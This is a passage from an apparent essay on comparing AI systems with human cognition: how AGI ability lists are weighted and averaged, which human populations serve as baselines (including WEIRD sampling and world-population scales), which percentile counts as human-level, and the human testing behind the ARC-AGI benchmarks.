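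| List | Abilities on which the system falls short | Coverage with equal weights | Coverage if the weak abilities count double | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval | 80% (8 of 10) | 67% | 84 | 20 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Learning; memory; metacognition | 70% (7 of 10) | 54% | 76 | 20 |
| OECD | Metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; manipulation; robotic intelligence | 56% (5 of 9) | 38% | 64 | 20 |

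The system is the same in every row. Its lack of a body doesn't affect its result on the first list, which leaves out movement, but it counts against the system on two of the nine scales in the OECD's list. Two lists have a separate item for self-knowledge, which the system is poor at. The first list includes self-knowledge under memory retrieval, where four of the ten points are for not making things up.

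Even these figures are generous, because the system is counted as passing two items that involve a body. Generation on DeepMind's list includes controlling a body, and the OECD's description of social interaction includes having one. If the system failed both items as well, its equal-weight coverage would fall to 60% on DeepMind's list and 44% on the OECD's.

Averages are higher than coverage because the system gets some credit for its weak abilities. A "weakest ability" rule, which uses only the lowest score, gives 20 on all three lists. Its advantage is that splitting or merging the system's strengths doesn't affect the result. But it would also give 20 to a far less capable system that scored 20 on everything.

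### Averages and weakest abilities

Fourati objects to averages because they let a strength make up for a severe weakness. His alternative uses a family of means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters.

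Fourati applied this to GPT-5's ten domain scores, using a total of 58%, one point above the current figure. The ordinary average was 58%, the geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean was 0%. He then averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

These figures are less precise than they look. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5's score for memory storage were 0.1% instead of zero, its geometric mean would be about 31%, not 16%, although no realistic test could detect such a difference. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would be three points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

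Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and there is no reason they should match. At least part of his argument from psychology is better. He cites research showing that poor working memory can limit reasoning, which suggests that some weaknesses hold other abilities back. He also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others, but this doesn't show that a strength can't compensate for a weakness.

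Human cases also count against the strictest rule, which scores general intelligence by the weakest ability. A deaf adult might score close to zero on auditory processing, and the rule would then put their general intelligence close to zero, which is absurd. Losing the ability to form lasting memories is much more disabling. How far one ability can compensate for another therefore depends on which abilities they are, and a single value of p can't represent that.

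*A Definition of AGI* concedes much of Fourati's objection. It warns that its total score could be misleading, since a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory storage. It recommends publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

### How many abilities memory is

When all domains have equal weight, an ability's share of the total depends on how the list is divided. *A Definition of AGI* gives memory three of its ten domains, or 30% of the total. On DeepMind's list memory is one faculty, or two if learning is included, and on the OECD's it shares a single scale with knowledge and learning. Merging the three memory domains into one and averaging their scores would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65%. Leaving out speed instead would raise it to 60%. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out, arguing that it depends partly on hardware and network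 connections, but they want evaluators to measure it separately.

*A Definition of AGI* defends its equal weights by saying that they favour breadth, but acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. Small differences between total scores therefore mean little.

Weights can be based on data if they are for a specific purpose. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important different capabilities were for their work, and used the answers as weights. An employer could sensibly use such weights to decide where to try out an AI system, but they would measure coverage of the human mind poorly, because abilities that matter mainly outside paid work would get little weight.

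### What the lists leave out

*A Definition of AGI* excludes movement and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. This boundary is reasonable for a claim about cognition, but it isn't sharp, because catching a ball requires prediction as well as arm movement, and the paper's speed domain includes moving a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, but their first version doesn't cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail. They note that all three could be useful for a system that helps with cooking.

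Emotion appears on all three lists, mostly as something to recognise or express. *A Definition of AGI* puts recognising emotion in a face under image captioning, and understanding how another person feels under common sense. The OECD includes emotional skills as a dimension of social interaction. A system could do well on all of this without feeling anything. The OECD drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta release, according to its technical report.

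Only the OECD has a separate scale for creativity. Burnell and colleagues argue that creative work has to be both new and good, and that people disagree about what is good, especially when something is entirely new. They instead test some of the abilities behind creativity, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. *A Definition of AGI* has similar tasks, including listing uses for a pencil. But someone who can think of fifty uses for a pencil may never write a good story, so these tests probably miss much of what people mean by creativity.

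### What everyone can do

A deeper problem is that any list based on differences between people misses abilities that everyone shares. If all 1,000 adults in the earlier example know that a dropped glass will fall, their scores on that question don't vary, so the scores can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis could never find the ability behind them, however important it is.

Prunty and colleagues make a similar point about lists of job skills. Employers look for the skills that distinguish one candidate from another, and assume that every adult can see, reason and communicate well enough for ordinary work. This assumption is unsafe for AI, because a system can have more factual knowledge than any person and still be unreliable at perceiving and acting in a cluttered natural setting. Prunty and colleagues therefore focus their list of 18 capabilities on those that workers share, including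 memory, control of attention, an understanding of objects and space, and communication.

The other frameworks partly solve this problem. *A Definition of AGI* adds questions about common sense, including the one about the glass bottle, and many of its tasks are easy for people. Burnell and colleagues have a stronger solution because they draw on experiments and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that nearly everyone has. Neither approach guarantees a complete list, since researchers may not think to test something that no healthy adult gets wrong.

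### Whether human categories fit machines

The correlations behind the CHC model come from testing people. People who do well on some memory tests usually do well on others, so a few tests can be used to estimate a person's memory in general. A machine might pass those tests and fail another memory test, and its abilities might also divide up differently. Language models, for example, receive text directly as encoded fragments of words, while people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues count receiving text this way as a form of perception, and propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and point out that some machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

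Their main reply is that the list describes what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. On this view, the distinction between short-term and long-term memory comes from the human brain and may not apply to AI. The important questions are how much a system can remember, how accurately and for how long. *A Definition of AGI* keeps the human distinction and casts doubt on workarounds, such as searching a database of documents instead of learning from experience.

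The two approaches can disagree about a simple case. Suppose a model writes a user's shopping list to a file on Monday, and the harness, the software around the model, shows it the file on Friday. The user asks what to buy, and the system answers correctly. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, so for them the system has remembered the list. By the reasoning in *A Definition of AGI*, the file may only be masking the fact that the model has learned nothing.

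## Choosing which people to compare with

Anyone comparing AI with human cognition has to choose which people to compare it with, and the choice affects how high the AI ranks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report an average of about 70% for specialists in the relevant subject and 85 to 88% for the leading models of the time. Those models would have ranked even higher among fifteen-year-olds or everyone alive than among specialists.

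### Who is in, and who is out

*Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, compares AI systems with adults who have the skill in question. For example, it compares a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues chose adults who have finished upper secondary education (high school in the United States), because real situations require knowledge and abilities that usually mature only in adulthood and that people usually sharpen through formal education.

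Other researchers recruit from the general public. ReliabilityBench, a set of questions on sums, scrambled words, geography and science, includes results from 189 residents of the United States and Britain. Some researchers use professionals. The evaluation group METR, for example, measures the length of a software task by how long a software engineer takes to complete it.

| People | Where they set the standard | Reason | Mainly left out |
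|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with the relevant skill | *Levels of AGI* | Only people who have learned a task show what doing it well looks like | Everyone who never learned it |
| Well-educated adults | *A Definition of AGI* | They have a broad range of developed abilities | Children; adults with little schooling |
| Adults with upper secondary education | Burnell and colleagues | Real situations draw on adult, schooled abilities | Children; adults who left school early |
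| The general public | ReliabilityBench | No special training needed | Children; people in other countries |
| Professionals | GPQA Diamond; METR's software tasks | Only they normally do the work | Nearly everyone |
| All living people | Romero and colleagues | No group gets special treatment | Nobody, in principle |

When a comparison leaves people out, we can calculate how uncertain its claim about "humans" becomes. Suppose the world had 100 people, of whom 70 had finished upper secondary school. A system at the median of those 70 outperforms 35 of them. It outperforms between 35 and 65 of all 100, depending on how it compares with the other 30, and testing only the 70 can't narrow that range. For written algebra the number is probably close to 65, because the other 30 include toddlers and people who never went to school. For telling edible plants from poisonous ones, it could be much lower.

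A school certificate is also a poor guide to a person's present abilities. A retired teacher with dementia meets Burnell and colleagues' requirement, while a gifted carpenter who left school at 14 does not. Many people with an intellectual disability would not meet it either.

### The healthy adult as the norm

Some people would reply that a claim about what humans can do is obviously about healthy adults. A baby or someone with a broken leg is not a counterexample to "humans can walk." On this view, a machine has to match healthy adults because they show what human cognition is like when it is fully developed and undamaged.

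There is also a practical reason to leave some people out of the comparison. Romero and colleagues, who want to count everyone, concede that their standard includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and that it may be easier for AI to meet than one based on educated, healthy people. Under that standard, a company could announce "human-level" performance partly because its system had outperformed infants.

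But "healthy" and "typical" describe different people. An 80-year-old typically finds it harder to learn new names than a 30-year-old does, and this need not be a sign of illness. Most people also have some cognitive weakness, so if "healthy" means having none, a healthy adult may be nearly as hard to find as the average man Daniels looked for among the airmen.

The norm of a healthy adult has a worse consequence when someone uses it to define a human mind. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to plan a journey or remember a visitor's name. If a human mind required those abilities, this person would no longer have one, and a baby would not have one yet. So although a healthy adult is a reasonable standard for judging a machine's performance, it is a bad definition of humanity. Romero and colleagues stress that their scales measure the chance of success at particular tasks, not anyone's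 worth.

### Western samples

Researchers who set out to test typical adults usually end up with a narrower group. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reports that most of the evidence in psychology comes from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. It cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In one prominent journal, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. A random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

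Comparing AI systems only with Western students can mislead, because on some tests these students are at the far end of the human range. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads or fins at their ends. In the 1960s, researchers tested people in 16 societies by lengthening the line that looks shorter until the two seemed equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer, while for the San, foragers of the Kalahari, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggested that people become susceptible to the illusion by growing up among the square corners of carpentered buildings. A vision system that showed the illusion would therefore seem humanlike if compared with the undergraduates, but inaccurate if compared with the San.

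There is a similar gap in how people share money. In the Dictator Game, a person decides how to split real money with an anonymous stranger, who can't refuse the offer. Across 15 societies, American adults made the highest average offers, nearly double those of the Hadza in Tanzania and the Tsimane in Bolivia. These Americans weren't students, so the difference isn't just a result of testing undergraduates.

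The choice of people can affect which answer counts as correct. In another experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe, people sat at a table and saw an arrow that pointed, for example, to their right, which was also north. They then turned around to face a second table with two arrows and picked the one that matched the first. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed to their right, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, chose the one that pointed north. Psychologists disagree about how to interpret such results, but neither choice is a failure of memory. A test that accepted only one of them would score one of these groups as bad at the task.

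Western city-dwellers don't always do better than people in small-scale societies. When asked to name a maple, city-dwellers tend to call it a tree, whereas people in those societies usually think of such plants by kind, as maples or oaks.

None of this evidence shows how many people outside the West would outperform an AI system. Much of it concerns perception, preferences and habits of thought rather than levels of ability, and Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to have a great deal in common. But they argue that researchers can't learn which findings are universal by testing one unusual group. According to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), Western researchers and study samples still dominate.

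### Whose answers language models resemble

Language models complicate the comparison further, because they learn from text that particular people wrote. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust, family and politics. They sampled 1,000 responses to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the greater the distance, the less the model's answers resembled the nation's, with a correlation of −0.70.

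That figure comes from the survey of values and attitudes, where most questions have no right answer, but the paper's abstract presents it as a result about cognitive tasks.

Two smaller tests measure something closer to cognition. In one, the model was given three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and had to pick the two most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. The model favoured pairs from the same category to about the same extent as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, it had to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am …". It favoured personal characteristics over family ties and social roles, as Western people tend to.

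Neither way of pairing the words is wrong, so even these tests show which people the model resembled, not which people it could outperform. All but one of the 31 populations in the word test took it on the same website, whose visitors probably don't represent their countries well. The model was also an outlier on some dimensions of the values survey, so it wasn't simply answering as an American would. These results are for a model from 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

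*Which Humans?* gives a reason for caution when a language model matches a Western sample, since people much like those in the sample probably wrote much of the model's training text. IT Brief Australia quotes Atari advising people in industry to "be allergic to the term human".

### A scale that counts everyone

One way to avoid favouring a group, proposed by Romero and colleagues, is to measure AI on a scale based on the whole world's population. Their proposal builds on a method called ADeLe. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed ADeLe because an ordinary benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025).

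ADeLe rates each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. For example, a question might say that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues described every level and had OpenAI's GPT-4o use the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

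A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to the share of people who succeed. They began with knowledge, where the levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. Using statistics on how many people reach each stage, they estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is nearly everyone at level 1, one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3. They then applied this rule of thumb to all the other scales.

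By this rule, about one person in 2,000 can answer a question at level 4.3. Llama would get half of such questions right, while people would average 0.05%. So at most one person in 1,000 could match Llama on a set of them, since otherwise the average would be higher. Perhaps nobody could, if the knowledge is spread across different people, with one knowing about beetles and another about polymers. This conclusion depends on the rule of thumb, as Zhou and colleagues had not tested their questions on the world's population.

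### One question, two populations

Romero and colleagues tried to make the rule more rigorous by estimating p, the share of the world's population that would answer each question correctly. Their formula is L = −log_B(p), where B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Its numbering starts one level lower than in the rule of thumb.

Suppose an AI system can answer a question about compound interest that 50% of university students but only 5% of the world's population can answer. The question's level is −log₁₀(0.5), or about 0.3, when measured against students, and −log₁₀(0.05), or about 1.3, when measured against the world's population. It is exactly one level harder for the world's population because their success rate is ten times lower.

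Prunty and colleagues use yet another group to define their levels. They also rate questions from 0 to 5, but most adults would meet the demands of their level 1. A "level 3" therefore means little unless we know which population was used to define it.

Romero and colleagues took their human results from five sources.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
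| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | School pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests | About 97,000 people, mostly students and mostly in the United States; about 145,000 English speakers; small Chinese and German groups | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 people from a British health study of adults who joined at 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78 | 401 |

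These five sources include no young children and probably very few people who never went to school. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which is not among them, tests literacy and numeracy in national samples of people aged 16 to 65. It would represent ordinary adults better than groups of students do, but it too leaves out children and older people.

Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the world's population would do on questions that had been tested on narrower groups. One PISA question, for example, gives a formula for walking, n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a pace in metres. It asks how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. 19% of the pupils got it right. The researchers gave a language model the question, this percentage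 and a description of the pupils, and asked how likely a random person anywhere in the world would be to answer correctly. The model had to allow for differences in schooling, forgetting, age, health and other factors. They used five models, with 27 versions of the prompt.

### How good the estimates are

Nobody knows the true worldwide figures, so Romero and colleagues checked the models on an easier problem whose answer they already knew. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as the women or the people from one country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. The predictions were off by an average of about 3 or 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

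These errors are easier to interpret when compared with those of a much simpler method, which is to assume that everyone performs exactly as well as the subgroup. Romero and colleagues also report this method's results but give the comparison little attention.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the five language models | 0.030 to 0.043 | 0.121 to 0.164 |
| Average error of the subgroup's own rate | 0.068 | 0.129 |
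| Correlation of the models' predictions with the true rates | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation of the subgroup's own rate with the true rates | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, all five models had a smaller error than the simple method. On TIMSS, only two did, and by less than one percentage point. All five were worse than the simple method at telling harder TIMSS questions from easier ones. The comparison is not quite exact, because the figures for the simple method are averages across subgroups, while each model's figures seem to pool thousands of predictions. Even so, there is no sign that the models' TIMSS predictions were much better than the numbers they had been given.

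The models also did worse for some countries than others. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia. For a cluster that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, which is no better than guessing which questions are harder. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance grows. They may be right, but a method for estimating the whole world's abilities needs to work in Egypt and Indonesia. The result also suggests that the Western slant Atari and colleagues found in a model's answers can affect its estimates of other people's abilities.

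The model did well in the ICAR check, but it only had to predict a group's results from those of a subgroup within it, and everyone in both had taken the test. Extending the predictions to the world's population means guessing how toddlers, people who can't read and people who have never seen a multiple-choice question would do, which the check doesn't test.

### What one level is worth

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to test whether each additional level makes success ten times rarer. For each ability, they kept the questions that demanded at least as much of that ability as of anything else. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each level, expressed as a power of ten, and fitted a straight line to the averages. If the line rises by m per level, the base B is 10^m, so a slope of 1 would give the expected base of 10.

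The bases, meaning how many times rarer success becomes with each level, were about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 7 for metacognition, 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going up three levels therefore makes success about 125 times rarer on the knowledge scale, only about four times rarer on the comprehension scale and more than 30,000 times rarer on the volume scale. With a base of 10, it would be 1,000 times rarer on every scale. A chart that shows a system at level 4 for both comprehension and volume makes two very different achievements look equal.

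The exact bases deserve little confidence because they depend on the language models' guesses about the world, and each line is fitted to at most five averages. For comprehension, the line explains only 43% of the variation in those averages. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, as if harder questions were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. School tests also contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer, which may have made some of the lines too flat. A single base is still unlikely to fit every ability, since Zhou and colleagues derived theirs from education statistics and extended it to everything else.

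### Matching the people to the claim

Romero and colleagues compare their scale to the metre, which people defined by reference to the Earth but can use to measure anything. Once the scale exists, researchers can place any group on it. For example, schoolchildren might be above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge. This is a good defence of using everyone to fix the unit, but it doesn't settle which group a system should have to match.

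The right comparison group depends on what the claim is for. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system can read X-rays should compare it with radiologists, because most people can't read an X-ray and beating them wouldn't show that the system can. A designer of puzzles that keep bots off a website needs a much wider group, including any children, 85-year-olds and people with intellectual disabilities who use the site, because the site will treat anyone who fails as a bot.

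A fair rule for claims about humans in general is to choose the people who make one's own claim harder to establish. Someone who says that AI matches humans should usually compare it with healthy, educated adults, because including infants would make AI look better. A claim that AI lacks an ability humans have should take everybody into account, including people who also lack it. But the hardest group to match can vary with the ability, and for naming trees it may be villagers who never finished school.

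When researchers can't recruit the people they want, they should limit their claim to the people they tested. For example, if only American undergraduates took the test, researchers should claim only that the system matched American undergraduates.

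## Choosing the point on the human range: typical, expert, best or all together

Choosing which people to compare an AI system with doesn't determine how well it has to perform relative to them. It might have to match a typical person, an expert, the best person alive, or everyone's skills combined.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), gives names to several of these points. Its percentiles are relative to skilled adults, and its examples date from 2023.

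| Level | Human standard | Example of a narrow system | Example of a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

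Counting only skilled adults makes a big difference when a skill is rare. Suppose one adult in 100 can play the violin. A robot as good as the median violinist is better than 99.5% of adults (half of the violinists and everyone who can't play), but in this framework it is only Competent. Nearly every adult can hold an everyday conversation, so for that skill the median of skilled adults is close to the median of all adults.

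Morris and colleagues distinguish performance, how well a system does a task, from generality, how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A Competent AGI would have to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and could be much better on some. In September 2023, they judged that leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. The mathematics rating is long out of date.

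The framework doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most". Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite also being inconsistent across tasks. But they also write that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not an AGI at that level. A system that failed two ordinary tasks out of 100 would probably qualify by the first standard but not the second.

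Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to Morris and colleagues' framework because it allows only two kinds of system, narrow and general. The objection is fair, since a system that is Competent at 45 of 100 tasks is neither narrow like AlphaGo nor general, and the framework has no category for it.

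### What each point is good for

The median suits claims about ordinary people, such as whether a system could do what a typical adult does in a week. It is a poor guide to whether the system does something well. If 60 of 100 people fail a question, the median person fails it too, so a program that left the answer blank would match the median.

The 90th and 99th percentiles are more useful for tasks that people would otherwise take to an expert. Someone who needs a contract, for example, wants it drafted by a person who is better than the average adult who has tried drafting one. But these percentiles are hard to measure. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%, and a sample of ten has a 90% chance. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 300 people, and even then the estimate of the 99th percentile would depend on about three of them.

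A claim that a system is superhuman needs a comparison with the best individual. How much it means to beat the best depends on how many people have tried the task, and for how long. Millions of people have played chess, some for most of their lives, while the best player of a puzzle invented last month may have spent an hour on it. Machines can also help people set records. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2882, in 2014. The research group AI Impacts wrote in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that this is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

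Humanity's pooled skills are a relevant standard for questions about whole societies, such as whether AI systems could run an economy without people, but they are far too strict a standard for a single system. Pooling can also overstate what ordinary people can do. If ten people try ten puzzles and each solves a different one, the pooled human score is ten out of ten, even though each person solved only one.

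### How wide the human range is

The choice of point would matter much less if people were all nearly the same. David Wechsler, the psychologist who created some of the most widely used IQ tests, thought that people differ less than most suppose. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (first published in 1935), he measured the range by ranking every 1,000 people from lowest to highest and dividing the 999th score by the second. He left out the first and last because extreme values are often errors.

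Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, the largest of which covered the heights of 96,239 American soldiers. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 1.28 for height, 1.86 for pulse rate and 2.44 for weight. Mental abilities generally varied more, with ratios of 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning task. Even so, he concluded that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely able person, though this small difference leads to a vast difference in what they produce.

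The psychologist William Stephenson admired the book but doubted its mental ratios. His review, also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, describes an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, on which the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. Each question had a time limit, and the slowest people rarely finished a question within it. He pointed out that examiners could raise the ratio into the hundreds by adding questions and time, without any change in the people taking the test.

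A ratio only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. If two people have temperatures of 36°C and 37.4°C, the ratio is 1.04 in Celsius, 1.03 in Fahrenheit and less than 1.005 in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. IQ has no true zero. If psychologists added 100 points to everybody's IQ, the order of people and the gaps between them would stay the same, but scores of 60 and 138 would become 160 and 238, and their ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 1.5. Wechsler compared mental capacity to volume, as in the capacity of a skull or a pair of lungs. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with Wechsler's conclusion. The arithmetic supports Turkheimer, since volume has a true zero and a unit while intelligence has neither.

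Two accurate descriptions of the same range of chess skill can make it look very different in width. Carlsen's rating of 2882 is only 3.6 times a beginner's rating of about 800. But the Elo system, which produces these ratings, is designed so that a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Carlsen's lead of 2,082 points therefore implies a score of roughly 160,000 to 1.

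Another way to measure the human range is by how long AI took to cross it. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, a blog post, describes an argument that AI would cross it very fast, because the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. Its author found the argument convincing until he saw the histories compiled by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts.

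| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Human beginner, before 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | Human beginner | Better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Human beginner | Strong professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet, a test of recognising pictures | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

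These dates are approximate. AI Impacts found no good source for the ratings of early chess programs. It used 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that the steps between Go ranks seem to be smaller at the top. AI Impacts had no overall measure of StarCraft performance, so *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) judges players by whether they could beat one another.

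The histories refute the idea that AI always crosses the whole human range at once. But they don't show how much people differ in natural ability, because the distance from a beginner to a champion includes years of practice. The ImageNet figure, from AI Impacts, also covers a narrower range, since it ends at a trained person rather than the best one. And the number of years AI takes depends on the speed of AI research as well as the width of the human range. With the methods and computers of 2026, AI could cover the same distance in months.

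### ARC-AGI-3 and its human testers

On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, how AI compares with humans can depend heavily on the choice of point. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the puzzles, has at different times compared AI systems with the second-best player, the median player, and what a group of players could do between them.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. In one game, the player has to carry a symbol across a map and transform it on the way so that it matches another object. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on ideas that the designers consider basic, such as that objects persist and things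 fall. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

ARC Prize counts only a player's first run at a game because the games are meant to measure how efficiently someone learns. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that players use actions to explore a game and then to carry out a plan, so the total number of actions reflects both.

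ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It reports 458 participants in its April study, 486 in the technical paper and about 500 in its September report. It didn't select them for any skill or make them representative of a wider population. Participants played for 90 minutes and earned about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They tried about nine games each and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes on any one of them.

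ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI-3 games are "100% solvable by humans". *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people solved each game, out of about ten who tried it. A hard game can pass this test by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will solve it. Since participants tried 414 candidate games, a few of the 135 that ARC Prize kept may be harder than they appear.

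The April study also includes results for the 25 public games. Players made 342 attempts and solved the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts. If every game counts equally, the average success rate is 45%. Success rates vary widely between games, as these six show.

| Game | Attempts | Full solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
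| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Only six of the 25 games had a success rate above 50% among players, and four had a rate of exactly 50%. The median player failed at the other 15. If the results for bp35 are typical, at most about one person in seven could solve all 25.

The 42% figure may understate people's ability. Many players came close to finishing. On bp35, for example, another four completed eight of the nine levels. Some may also have given up early, since the pay rewarded moving on from a hard game to an easier one. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. On the other hand, ARC Prize made the public games easier than the private ones it uses to score AI systems. People's success rate on the private games is presumably lower, but ARC Prize has not published it.

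The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had the same problem. Its leaderboard listed people at 100% because at least two people had solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from ARC Prize's data that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks used to score AI systems. The same leaderboard's 98% human score for the original ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who attempted all 100 tasks. ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, but the two figures make it look slightly easier.

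### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize scores an AI system on each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squaring the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system can't score 100% on a game without finishing it.

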